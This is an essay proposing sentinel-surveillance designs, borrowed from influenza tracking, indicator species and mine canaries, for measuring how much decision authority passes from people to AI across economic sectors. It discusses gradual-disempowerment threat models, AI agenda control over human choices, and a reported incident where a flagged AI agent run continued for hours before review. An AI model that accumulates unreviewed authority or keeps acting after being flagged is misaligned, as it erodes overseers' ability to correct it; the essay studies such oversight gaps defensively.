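# Sentinel surveillance from epidemiology and ecology as a design for tracking AI delegation

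## What sentinel surveillance is and why it might be used to watch AI delegation

Sentinel surveillance is a way of learning about a large population by watching a small part of it closely. Public health agencies use it to follow common diseases, and ecologists use a related method to judge the state of habitats. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends it for influenza, and WHO's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013) describe it as the routine, systematic collection of data from a limited number of sites. Each place, group or organism watched is called a sentinel site, and the larger population being studied is the target population.

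The case for sentinel surveillance is mostly practical. Gathering data from every clinic is expensive, and the data are hard to keep timely and accurate. WHO judges that, for common conditions, such broad collection generally adds little to what a small, well-designed system provides. The question here is whether the design would also work in a very different setting, to track how decisions pass from people to AI systems across the whole economy. The sentinels would be a panel of economic sectors, or of firms within them.

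### Influenza in France, stoneflies in a stream

Most people who catch influenza never take a laboratory test, so no country has a direct count. European countries instead rely on a small set of general practitioners (GPs). According to ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, these doctors usually make up 1–5% of the physicians in a country or region. They report how many new patients they have seen with influenza-like illness, and some swab a subset of those patients so a laboratory can check how much of the illness is influenza.

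France's *Sentinelles* network had fewer, with 458 volunteer GPs in 2017 out of 61,535 in the country, or about 0.8%, according to *Influenza epidemics observed in primary care from 1984 to 2017 in France*. Each week they report how many patients meet a case definition, a fixed rule that here requires a sudden fever above 39°C, muscle pain and respiratory symptoms. Statisticians then scale the reports up. *Improving regional influenza surveillance through a combination of automated outbreak detection methods* explains that the weights depend on how many GPs took part in each area that week, how many practise there and how many people live there. If ten of the 1,000 GPs in a hypothetical region of one million people see 30 cases between them in a week, each case stands for 100, and the regional estimate is 3,000 cases, or 300 per 100,000 inhabitants. The margin of error is wide because only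 ten doctors report.

The ecological version uses an indicator species, one whose presence, abundance or health is evidence about its environment. Stoneflies are a standard example. Young stoneflies live on stream beds and take their oxygen from the water. When sewage enters a stream, bacteria feed on it and use up the oxygen, and stoneflies are among the first insects to disappear. A biologist who turns over stones in the same stretch every spring and finds fewer stoneflies has reason to suspect trouble, perhaps before the trout die, even without having tested the water when the sewage came through. Ecologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such inferences.

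The GPs' patients and the stoneflies support different kinds of inference. The patients belong to the French population, so the inference is from a sample to the whole. Stoneflies aren't a sample of trout, but their decline can be an early sign of harm to trout because the same water affects both and stoneflies succumb sooner. A panel of sectors would rely on both kinds of inference. Its sectors are part of the economy, but its designers would choose them largely because, like stoneflies, they were expected to be affected first, in this case by AI taking over decisions.

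### Detecting a change, following a trend, estimating a level

People tend to expect one sentinel system to detect a change early, follow a trend and estimate a level. Each use has different requirements for the sites.

Trends are the easiest thing to follow. If the sentinel sites pick up a constant fraction *b* of the true rate, the observed rate doubles when the true rate doubles. Nobody needs to know *b*, provided it stays the same from week to week. This is why, in WHO's account, simply describing the timing of the influenza season does not require robust systematic sampling.

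Estimating a level does require knowing *b*, or choosing the sites so that it is close to 1. WHO therefore asks for careful site selection and an unbiased way of choosing which patients to test when the aim is to measure how much influenza a population has.

Influenza sentinel networks are less suited to early detection than their name suggests. WHO states that its standards do not describe a system for rapidly detecting new strains, because that requires noticing an event while it is still local and involves few people. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Protocol for National Influenza Sentinel Surveillance* (2015) likewise warns against using sentinel sites as the sole source of early warning, and calls for a second system alongside them that takes in reports of unusual events from the whole health service. Suppose 20 people catch a new strain and each sees a different GP, picked at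 random from the whole of France. With 0.8% of GPs in the network, the chance that at least one of the 20 sees a sentinel doctor is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. A real outbreak would probably start in one town, quite possibly one with no sentinel doctor. The same network works well once 100,000 people a week are going to the doctor, because its GPs then see about 800 of them.

So a sparse network can detect the start of an ordinary influenza season, which is a rise in something already widespread, but will usually miss the first cases of something new. AI delegation looks more like the ordinary season, because algorithms already make some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics. The first cases are long past, so a panel would have to detect the rise. But influenza returns every year, so past seasons provide a baseline, while a general handover of decisions would happen only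 once, if at all, and would have no such baseline.

The jobs also conflict. Sectors that delegate to AI first are good for early detection but bad for estimating the overall level of delegation, because they overstate how much the others delegate. Weighting of the French kind does not fix this, because it requires at least some reporting doctors in each area, and a sector with no site on the panel produces no reports to weight.

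### Using AI and letting it decide

AI adoption means any use of AI by a firm or worker, whoever makes the decisions. AI delegation means that authority to decide or act passes from people to an AI system, so that outcomes take effect without a person really deciding them.

In a hypothetical accounts office, an AI system reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and recommends paying or querying each one. If a clerk looks at every invoice and makes up her own mind, the office has adopted AI but delegated nothing. If the firm lets the system pay all invoices under €5,000 by itself, it has delegated those payments. Delegation also occurs in a less clear case, where the clerk must still click "approve" but receives 600 recommendations a day and clicks through them in batches. She formally approves the payments, but nobody has decided that they should be made.

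*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still give final approval.

Other writers define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute tasks, which would arguably cover the office where the clerk still decides everything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires the transfer to include responsibility and accountability as well as tasks. The narrower point, that doing the work can be separated from holding the authority, has some empirical support. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made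 distinct judgments about how much work an AI should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should remain.

The distinction matters for measurement because adoption figures are already high. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) cites a finding that 78% of organizations reported using AI in 2024. That figure has little room left to rise, and it would be the same whether or not the clerk reads the invoices. Job losses are also different from the loss of decision authority, which is the subject here. The accounts office could dismiss half its clerks and leave every decision to the rest, or keep them all and let the software decide.

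### The argument for wanting a warning

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to want early warning. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, and offers two explanations. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work, for example, has a reason to keep those citizens educated and reasonably content, whatever its politicians think of them.

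If AI does the work, that second support weakens, even if nobody intends it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to a competitor that lets AI choose suppliers and allocate capital faster. A state that keeps people in its administration and army fears falling behind one that replaces them with AI. Each step is reasonable for whoever takes it, and losses in one domain spread to others, for example when companies that have grown rich on AI use the money to shape regulation. On this argument, the result is a practically irreversible loss of human influence that happens without a single breakthrough or decisive moment.

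Kulveit and colleagues think the process could coincide with rapid growth and apparent prosperity, so the usual economic statistics might look excellent throughout. They also expect means of correction such as strikes, votes and consumer pressure to weaken as the process continues, so a late warning could reach people who can no longer do much about it. They therefore call for measuring, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of AI spending without supervision. They do not specify the critical thresholds.

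A set of notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, disputes this. It argues that unless AI systems are misaligned (pursuing something other than what people want), a concentration of power in a few people is more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would organise against it.

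Both objections seem strong against the claim that disempowerment is the default, but weaker as reasons not to measure. The same notes say that a gradual process leaves time to understand it and respond, which holds only if somebody is keeping track. A reply to the notes, *Also very rough response*, asks why formal power should continue to translate into real power, and gives the example of the United Kingdom, where much is done in the King's name. This is the clerk's problem on a national scale, and counting could settle at least part of it, though not whether the delegation does harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, so a high reading on a panel would be a reason to look closer, not proof of disaster.

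### Partial relatives

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the open web found no published design for a sector panel that tracks AI delegation, though so few searches could have missed one. They did find several pieces of work that partly resemble such a design.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) is the closest proposal. For software operations, it proposes measuring the fraction of deployment, repair and credentialing actions that AI tools initiate, and the rate at which people override them. For finance, it suggests studying whether trading, underwriting or fraud decisions become irreversible in practice before any substantive human review. These measure delegation in the sense used here, in sectors that a panel might well include. A panel would also need grounds for extending its results to sectors where nobody is measuring.

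Most of the other related work measures something close to delegation, but not delegation itself. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) covers technical exposure, meaning the work that AI could do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorts conversations with the AI model Claude by economic task and offers the patterns as leading indicators of economic effects. Payroll trackers such as the Stanford Canaries Dashboard follow employment. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator is enough and assembles a matrix of them, including investment, firm adoption, robot installations and electricity demand, but none of these records who made a decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does address authority. It analyses conversations with AI assistants on a large scale and finds people who appear to carry out AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. But it studies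 individuals, so it would miss a company that handed its purchasing over to AI without any employee having such a conversation.

### What a panel would have to get right

The panel's analysts would aim to give calibrated warnings, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Whether sectors could support this depends on five conditions, all of them open questions.

- Shared exposure. Do the same causes act on the panel and on the rest of the economy? The stonefly and the trout live in the same water. A bank's fraud desk and a hospital ward can buy the same AI models, but they answer to different regulators and bear different costs when a decision goes wrong.
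- Lead time. How long after the panel does the rest of the economy follow, and is the gap steady enough to plan around? If it is six months for one sector and ten years for another, a rise in the panel says little about when.
- Representativeness. Can results from the chosen sectors carry over to the others, directly or after weighting, given that the designers chose them for being unusual?
- A validated signal. Does the measurement move with delegation itself? When staff override an AI system less often, they may have stopped checking its work, or the system may be making fewer mistakes.
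- Limited reactivity. Do firms change their behaviour or their reporting because someone is counting? A company that expects regulators to act on the figures can add an approval step that nobody takes seriously, and its measured delegation would fall while its real delegation stayed where it was.

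## Defining and measuring a case of AI delegation

The panel needs a case definition before anyone can check those conditions, because lead times, weights and alarms all depend on case counts. Influenza surveillance shows that even a rough case definition can work.

### Fever, cough and ten days

WHO recommends defining influenza-like illness as an acute respiratory infection with a measured fever of at least 38°C and a cough that began within the last ten days. Some people with influenza never reach 38°C, and many people with a fever and a cough have something else. WHO accepts both kinds of error because the definition is meant for following trends, which doesn't require finding every case.

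*Revision of clinical case definitions* (Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues, 2017) describes how WHO arrived at this wording. The previous definition, from 1999, asked for a sudden fever above 38°C with a cough or sore throat and no other diagnosis. Only 31 of the 105 countries in a 2010 survey reported using it. The revisers dropped sore throat because it is hard to assess in infants and, in several studies, was associated with a lower likelihood of influenza. They dropped the condition about other diagnoses because it had excluded patients with asthma or heart failure. They also changed "above 38°C" to "38°C or above" because some doctors round a slightly higher reading down to 38 when recording it.

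A crude rule that everyone applies in the same way is better for following a trend than a precise rule that people apply differently. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have influenza one winter and 2,000 the next. A crude rule that catches 60% of cases in both winters gives counts of 600 and 1,200, which show the doubling. A more precise rule that relies on the doctor's judgement catches 90% of cases in the first winter but only 45% in the second, when doctors are too busy to apply it properly. It gives a count of 900 in both winters, so the increase doesn't show.

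A case definition's accuracy can change even when its wording stays the same. Epidemiologists describe that accuracy by the definition's sensitivity, the share of true cases it picks up, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves out. In a French network of doctors, *Performance of influenza case definitions for influenza community surveillance* found that the WHO definition had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 21.4%. Among pregnant women in India, Peru and Thailand, *Performance of Symptom-Based Case Definitions to Identify Influenza Virus Infection* found a sensitivity of 16% and a specificity of 98%. Sensitivity can also change from one winter to the next in the same place. In the Serbian city of Novi Sad, *Diagnostic Significance of Influenza Symptoms and Signs, and Their Variation by Type/Subtype* found that it was 11% in the winter of 2022/23 and 28% in the next.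 A network there could have counted about two and a half times as many true cases in the second winter without any increase in influenza. This is one reason why sentinel networks also send swabs from some patients to a laboratory.

### A rule for delegation

The main question about delegation is whether a person really decided, but records can't show this. A usable case definition therefore needs observable signs, comparable to fever and cough in an infection. A hypothetical definition might count a decision as delegated if an AI system selected the action, the action committed the firm to something (a payment, a refusal, a price), and nobody opened the underlying record before it took effect.

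In the accounts office, that rule would catch the payments that the software makes by itself and the batches that the clerk approves unopened. It would miss the invoices that she opens but doesn't read. It would also wrongly count an invoice that she approved unopened because she had just settled it with the supplier by phone. "No meaningful human review" would be closer to what matters, but two firms would probably interpret it differently. WHO's revisers removed "shortness of breath" from the criteria for severe cases partly because people often misread it to include a blocked nose. Checking only whether a person is present wouldn't be enough either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, treats it as a mistake to assume that human supervision stops a decision from being automated (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

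The threshold for counting work as delegated can affect the measured level of delegation more than anything the firm does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by the AI company Anthropic that AI at least "collaborates" in over 90% of Anthropic's research and development work but "leads" only 26% of it.

Several published scales could supply the threshold for counting a case of delegation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) also has five levels but in the opposite order,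 from H1, where AI handles the task alone, to H5, where AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. *HAS-Bench* (2026) uses that scale to set experimental conditions, with rules at each level for what the human may decide.

These scales describe how people and AI are meant to share the work, which may differ from how they share it in practice. The clerk with 600 recommendations a day is an "approver", one step short of full autonomy, whether or not she reads them. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user can be another AI, so an "approver" need not be a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much involvement an agent requests from its user. This measures the agent's actual behaviour, but a request doesn't guarantee a considered answer.

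### Five candidate measures

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, suggests watching for trends in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Two other possible measures are the share of decisions that take effect with no human step and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

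The share with no human step is probably the easiest to extract from a firm's logs. It misses the clerk's 600 clicks, since every click is a human step, and it depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose the accounts office receives 1,000 invoices a month. The software pays 950 of them, averaging €400, and a manager decides on the other 50, which average €20,000. The software then settles 95% of the payments but only 28% of the money. A share also can't show much further growth once it nears 100%. Pistillo and colleagues put human review of AI agents' activity at leading AI companies below 0.01%, which means the unreviewed share there is already above 99.99%.

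An override requires both a bad recommendation and a person who notices it, so the override rate is roughly the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people catch. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and staff catch 80% of its errors, they override 8% of recommendations. That rate falls to 1.6% if the AI's error rate drops to 2%, or if the AI stays the same and staff become so inattentive that they catch only 16% of its errors.

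Time per decision is most useful for ruling out that a person made the decisions. A clerk who handles 600 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has at most 45 seconds for each on average. If checking an invoice properly takes three minutes, she can't be deciding most of them herself. A long time per decision is only weak evidence that she did, because a record can sit open on her screen while she is at lunch.

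When AI agents act continuously, the delay before anyone intervenes also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They treat such delays as temporary, unintended delegation. Delays could grow quickly in a crisis, since a team that reviews 50 flagged cases a week would need nearly two years to clear 5,000.

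The scope of an AI system's authority depends largely on its permissions, such as which accounts it may pay from and up to what amount, though these cover only formal authority. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that scope needs its own measure because a single score could rank two very different agents equally. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy but little reach, while one with many tools that keeps consulting its user has low autonomy but wide reach. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they reserve for people and describe every case in which an agent made one anyway.

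Planted errors test whether a person is actually checking the work. For example, an auditor can put a bad invoice in a clerk's queue and see whether she stops it. US airport security already tests screeners by adding images of fictitious weapons to their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in AI agents' work, and flawed proposals among those sent to senior staff for authorisation. They know of no published test of this kind on the people who review what AI monitors flag.

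They also think that such tests probably overstate real detection, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. If the clerk stops 16 of 20 planted invoices, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. And auditors can plant only the errors they think of. This still seems the best of the five for distinguishing real review from rubber-stamping, and its separate estimate of the catch rate would help in interpreting the override rate.

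### Who could have settled or blocked the choice

None of these measures deals well with an AI system that decides nothing itself but draws up the list people choose from. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) include that case in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

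In a hypothetical purchasing committee of five people who decide by majority, any three can settle a choice, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose agency, and each would change the committee differently.

- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part. If the firm automates away two of the seats, any two of the remaining three members can decide, and the minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two.
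- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems join the deciders. If they take two of the five seats, a minimal coalition still has three members, but only one of the ten is entirely human.
- AI agenda control means that AI shapes the options. Five people still vote, but an AI system has cut 40 suppliers down to three. A count of the votes would show no change, yet no supplier can win unless the AI lists it, so the AI belongs to every coalition that could get a particular supplier chosen.

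Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options the AI left out. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for an indicator that would cover agenda control by measuring how often AI shapes consequential decisions for which people remain formally accountable.

In the model, the final stage of losing agency is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A family firm whose owner decides everything would also meet that condition, so analysts would need to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain. They also could not rely on the firm's rules alone, because under those rules the clerk can block any payment and so counts as a full participant.

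For a panel, the model would probably work better as a yearly inventory than as a weekly count. Someone would have to establish who can approve, block or shortlist options in each type of decision, but the answer would hold for thousands of decisions of that type. Boudreaux puts more weight on the trend than on any single measurement, and his group is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

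### Whether heavy use means lost power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, for example, they may simply be getting more of what they want. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, asking whether people can still predict how a system will behave, and sending reviewers examples they should flag.

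One respondent asks what "empowered" means, and whether the people in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who have no real power over the machine Minds, are empowered, pets, or both. Another compares AI to musical instruments. A piano lets a composer do things that a voice can't, whereas programming raw waveforms can produce any sound but doesn't empower people in the same way. This respondent concludes that the interface matters, and that future interfaces may suit AI systems better than people. A third supports testing reviewers but expects the tests to concentrate on failures that are easy to anticipate. Such tests would miss an institution that responds slowly to a correctly identified problem, or refuses to respond for fear of liability.

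The objection seems right about adoption figures, but it is weaker against a count of delegation, which measures who decides and not whether the result is good. If the Minds make nearly all of the Culture's important decisions, delegation there is close to 100%, however content the citizens are. The broader question of how to tell beneficial augmentation from the displacement of human influence remains, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority.

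If the clerk flags a planted invoice and the firm pays it anyway, she passes the test even though her decision had no effect. An auditor would therefore have to follow each planted invoice far enough to see whether the firm would have stopped the payment.

### Correcting the count for misclassification

Any workable rule will label some decisions wrongly. If analysts know its sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate how far the count is off. The observed share contains the delegated decisions that the rule catches plus the human decisions that it mislabels:

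observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a rule has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and labels 12% of decisions as delegated. The true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 ÷ 0.75, which is about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 decisions, AI made about 93, and the rule correctly labelled 75 of them as delegated. It also mislabelled 45 of the 907 decisions that people made, for the observed total of 120.

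If the same rule labels 5% of decisions as delegated, the formula gives an estimate of zero, because mislabelled human decisions alone would produce that 5%. False positives distort the measured rate most when delegation is still rare, which is a problem for early warning.

Small errors in specificity matter a great deal. With the observed share fixed at 12%, different assumptions about the rule give these results:

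| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 12.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 12.8% |

Analysts would have to estimate the rule's sensitivity and specificity from an audit, which would serve the same purpose as a laboratory swab in disease surveillance. An auditor might pick decisions at random and ask the person responsible, on the same day, what she had considered and why she agreed. If the audit finds 200 decisions that people really made, and the rule mislabelled ten of them as delegated, the estimated specificity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. Even if sensitivity were known exactly, the true share behind an observed 12% could then be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

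The correction also magnifies random error in the observed share, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. That divisor is 0.75 for the hypothetical rule, so an error grows by only about a third. For the WHO definition in the French network it is 0.11, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of about nine points in the estimate.

Trends are easier to estimate, but false positives make them look smaller. If true delegation doubles from 5% to 10%, the share observed under the hypothetical rule rises from 8.75% to 12.5%, an increase of less than half. The direction is still right as long as the rule's accuracy holds steady. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.93, perhaps because a software update changed how the logs record an opened invoice, the observed share would rise from 12% to nearly 14% even if who decides had not changed. If clerks got into the habit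 of opening records without reading them, sensitivity could fall too, and the rule would miss some of the growth in delegation. A panel would therefore need to repeat its audit regularly. When it changed its definition, it could run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as WHO advises for networks that want to switch to coded electronic records.

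## Shared exposure: why the sentinel's condition says anything about the rest

A count of delegated decisions in banks is evidence about hospitals only if banks and hospitals share an exposure. The coal miner's canary is a simple example, because the same gas harms both the bird and the miner in the same way.

### The canary, the pigeon and the lamp

Carbon monoxide forms in mines when coal dust, methane or timber burns without enough air. It has no colour, smell or taste, and it can linger after an explosion and kill rescuers. *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (Burrell and Seibert, 1916) explains that it combines with haemoglobin more readily than oxygen does, and that blood saturated with it can't take up oxygen. The chemistry is the same in birds and people, but a canary breathes much faster for its size, so the gas builds up in its blood sooner. The canary then falls off its perch, which a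 rescuer can easily see.

The Colliery Guardian (1913), a mining journal, reported experiments by the US Bureau of Mines. In air with 0.25% carbon monoxide, canaries showed distress after two minutes and collapsed after three. Mice showed distress after six minutes and collapsed after twelve. A man left the same atmosphere after 20 minutes with little discomfort, but became very sick an hour later and needed eight hours to recover, so how he felt was a much worse guide to the danger than the canary's condition. Pigeons breathe the same air and have the same blood chemistry, but they showed only slight distress after 11 minutes, so The Colliery Guardian called them not sensitive enough.

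The bird also has to be where the miner is. After an explosion in the Bureau's experimental mine in Pennsylvania, one air sample contained 0.16% carbon monoxide, while another, from an unventilated side passage 100 feet away, contained 1.89%. In the Bureau's tests, a bird in 0.16% stayed on its perch for 18 minutes, but Burrell and Seibert write that even 1.5% would overpower a man almost at once. A rescuer who left the canary at the first spot and walked into the side passage could have died while the bird was still on its perch.

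A safety lamp shares the miner's air but doesn't warn of carbon monoxide, because its flame responds to the oxygen level. The flame goes out when oxygen falls to about 17%. A resting man usually notices nothing until oxygen is down to about 10%, according to the British physiologist John Scott Haldane, whom Burrell and Seibert cite. The lamp can therefore warn him of low oxygen before he notices it, but it may burn fairly well in air with a fatal proportion of carbon monoxide.

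The Bureau's experimenters could measure the canaries' response repeatedly, because the birds recovered within minutes in good air and reacted just as fast the next time. A panel watching a one-off handover of decisions would lack this advantage.

### Halliday's framework for animal sentinels

Sentinels are harder to use for infections than for gases because an infection can reach the sentinel and the target population in different ways. *Animal sentinel surveillance* (Halliday, 2010) sets out a framework for judging animal sentinels that Halliday and five colleagues published in 2007. Its three components are the pathogen, the sentinel population and the target population, which is usually people. Judging a sentinel means asking how it responds to the pathogen, how it is related to the target population, and what route the pathogen takes to each.

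Like a case definition, a sentinel's response can be more or less sensitive and specific. American crows are very sensitive to West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread among birds and sometimes to people. Many infected crows die, and the public can report dead crows without a laboratory test. A death is less specific evidence of infection than an antibody because crows also die of other causes, but testing for antibodies requires someone to catch the animal and test its blood.

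A sentinel must at least share a location with the population it represents. Dogs meet this condition because they live with people. They can also share people's route of exposure, as they do for *Trypanosoma cruzi*, the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Bloodsucking insects carry it to both dogs and people, but one of the main carriers prefers to feed on dogs, so a dog, like the canary, has the same exposure as its owner but more of it. A survey in Mexico found antibodies to the parasite in 16% of dogs and 2% of people, and places with more infected dogs tended to have more infected people.

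Bluetongue virus shows what happens when species are exposed by different routes. Midges carry it to cattle, antelope and other ruminants in East Africa. Wild carnivores there also had antibodies, most likely from eating infected prey, and infection varied widely among carnivore species. An infected carnivore is therefore evidence about whatever it hunts, and a change in its diet could look like a change in the epidemic.

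How a sentinel was exposed is sometimes unknown. *Domestic Dogs Exposed to Orthopoxvirus in Urban Areas of Brazil* applied the framework to dogs in the state of Minas Gerais. The dogs had antibodies and lived close to people who might catch the virus, but it was unclear how the dogs had caught it, so a rise in infected dogs might mean a growing risk to their owners or only that more dogs were roaming.

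Halliday concludes that whether a species is a good sentinel depends on the question and the setting. The same is probably true of economic sectors. Finance might be a good sentinel for insurance but a poor one for construction.

### Lichens after the sulphur had gone

Lichens growing on trees are among the best-tested indicators of air pollution. *Qualitative scale for estimating sulphur dioxide air pollution in England and Wales* (Hawksworth and Rose, 1970) introduced a ten-point scale for estimating levels of sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, from the lichens on a tree. *Epiphytic lichens as indicators of air pollution by sulfur dioxide* (Goodman and Rose, 1973) found that zones mapped from lichens correlated with winter levels of the gas measured by instruments.

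A later test used the 93% fall in UK sulphur dioxide emissions, from 6.37 million tonnes in 1970 to 0.43 million in 2012. In *Air pollution and its effects on lichens, bryophytes, and lichen-feeding Lepidoptera*, Pescott, Simkin and colleagues (2015) compared lichen records from before and after 1980 in 10-kilometre squares across Britain. For each of seven species, they estimated the 1970 pollution level above which a square was more likely to have gained the species than to have lost or kept it. If the scale was right, the species it rated as sensitive should have been returning even to squares that were only moderately polluted in 1970, because even those had been too dirty for them.

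The seven species came out in almost exactly the order the scale gives, but its levels were less accurate. The scale puts the tolerance of *Hypogymnia physodes*, a fairly hardy lichen, at about 70 micrograms per cubic metre, and the new estimate was 58. For the more delicate *Usnea*, the scale gives about 40 and the new estimate was 26. All seven estimates were below the scale's values, so the scale was better at ranking places by pollution than at measuring how polluted they were.

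Lichens returned to London as well. APIS's *SO2 :: Lichens (general)*, a page from a British air pollution database, cites a survey that found 25 species within 16 kilometres of the centre that had not previously been recorded there in the twentieth century, including eight unseen for 200 years.

But as sulphur dioxide levels fell, other pollutants came to matter more. Davies, Bates and colleagues (2007), in *Diversity and sensitivity of epiphytes to oxides of nitrogen in London*, examined 334 ash trees and found 74 lichen species. Diversity fell where nitrogen oxides, which come largely from traffic, exceeded 70 micrograms per cubic metre. Purvis, Chimonides and colleagues, in *Which factors are responsible for the changing lichen floras of London?*, concluded that sulphur dioxide was no longer the main influence on the city's lichens. The 1970 scale can't simply be applied to nitrogen because,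 as APIS notes, a species sensitive to one pollutant isn't automatically sensitive to another. The lichen *Lecanora conizaeoides* even benefits from some sulphur dioxide and may be declining in places because the air is cleaner.

A surveyor in 2005 who found few lichens on an ash tree beside a busy London road and looked them up on the 1970 scale would probably have blamed sulphur dioxide, when the likelier cause was traffic. The lichens were still responding to the air, but they were a reliable guide to sulphur dioxide only while it was the dominant pollutant.

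Amphibians have a weaker record as sentinels. Halliday includes them as an example, with their declines as possible signs of habitat destruction, pollution, ultraviolet radiation or climate change. With so many possible causes, a decline is poor evidence for any one of them. Amphibians' permeable skin made it plausible that pollutants, at least, would harm them before other animals. Kerby and co-authors tested this in 2010 by comparing sensitivity to a range of chemicals across amphibians and other animals, and found that amphibians were not unusually sensitive overall. A frog may therefore be no better a warning of pollution than a fish in the same pond, even though both are exposed to the same water.

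### What sectors share and what they don't

For AI delegation, the counterpart of the gas is whatever makes it cheaper or more attractive to let AI decide. Several such causes reach most sectors at once. Firms in very different businesses buy access to the same few AI models, so an insurer and a hospital can get a better model or a lower price on the same day. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe also affects many sectors.

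Other causes differ from sector to sector. A wrong price set by AI may lose a shop a little money, while a wrong dose may get a hospital sued. Some decisions legally require a licensed professional's signature. Union agreements can reserve decisions about shifts or discipline for human managers. Access to data matters too, since an AI system can't use records it can't read, and a small builder may keep his in a notebook. Physical work is only a partial barrier, because software that can't repair a boiler can still decide which one the engineer repairs first.

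These differences affect how organisations come to delegate, as well as how quickly. In a hypothetical online shop, a manager gives an AI system permission to issue refunds by itself. In a hypothetical hospital, the same model drafts discharge decisions and a doctor must sign each one. If she is busy and the drafts are usually good, she may start signing without reading them. Both organisations would then be delegating decisions, but only the shop would have changed what the AI is permitted to do. An analyst who tracked only permissions would miss the change in the hospital and so underestimate the shop's value as a sentinel for it.

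### A common factor and sector-specific causes

Statisticians often describe this kind of situation with a common-factor model. Suppose analysts record the change in the share of delegated decisions in each sector every quarter, and standardise the figures so that each series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two hypothetical sectors, A and B, the model might be:

A = 0.8 × F + a

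B = 0.5 × F + b

F is the common factor, also standardised, and represents everything that pushes all sectors at once, such as better and cheaper models. The terms a and b represent sector-specific causes, such as a court ruling or a new union contract, and are by assumption unrelated to F and to each other. The numbers 0.8 and 0.5 are loadings, which are the correlations between each sector and F.

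Since F is the only thing that A and B share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so A explains 0.4² = 0.16, or 16%, of the variation in B. If delegation in A is two standard deviations above its average in a given quarter, the best guess for B is 0.8 standard deviations above its own average. Assuming normal distributions, the chance that B is above its average is then about 81%, compared with 50% without data on A.

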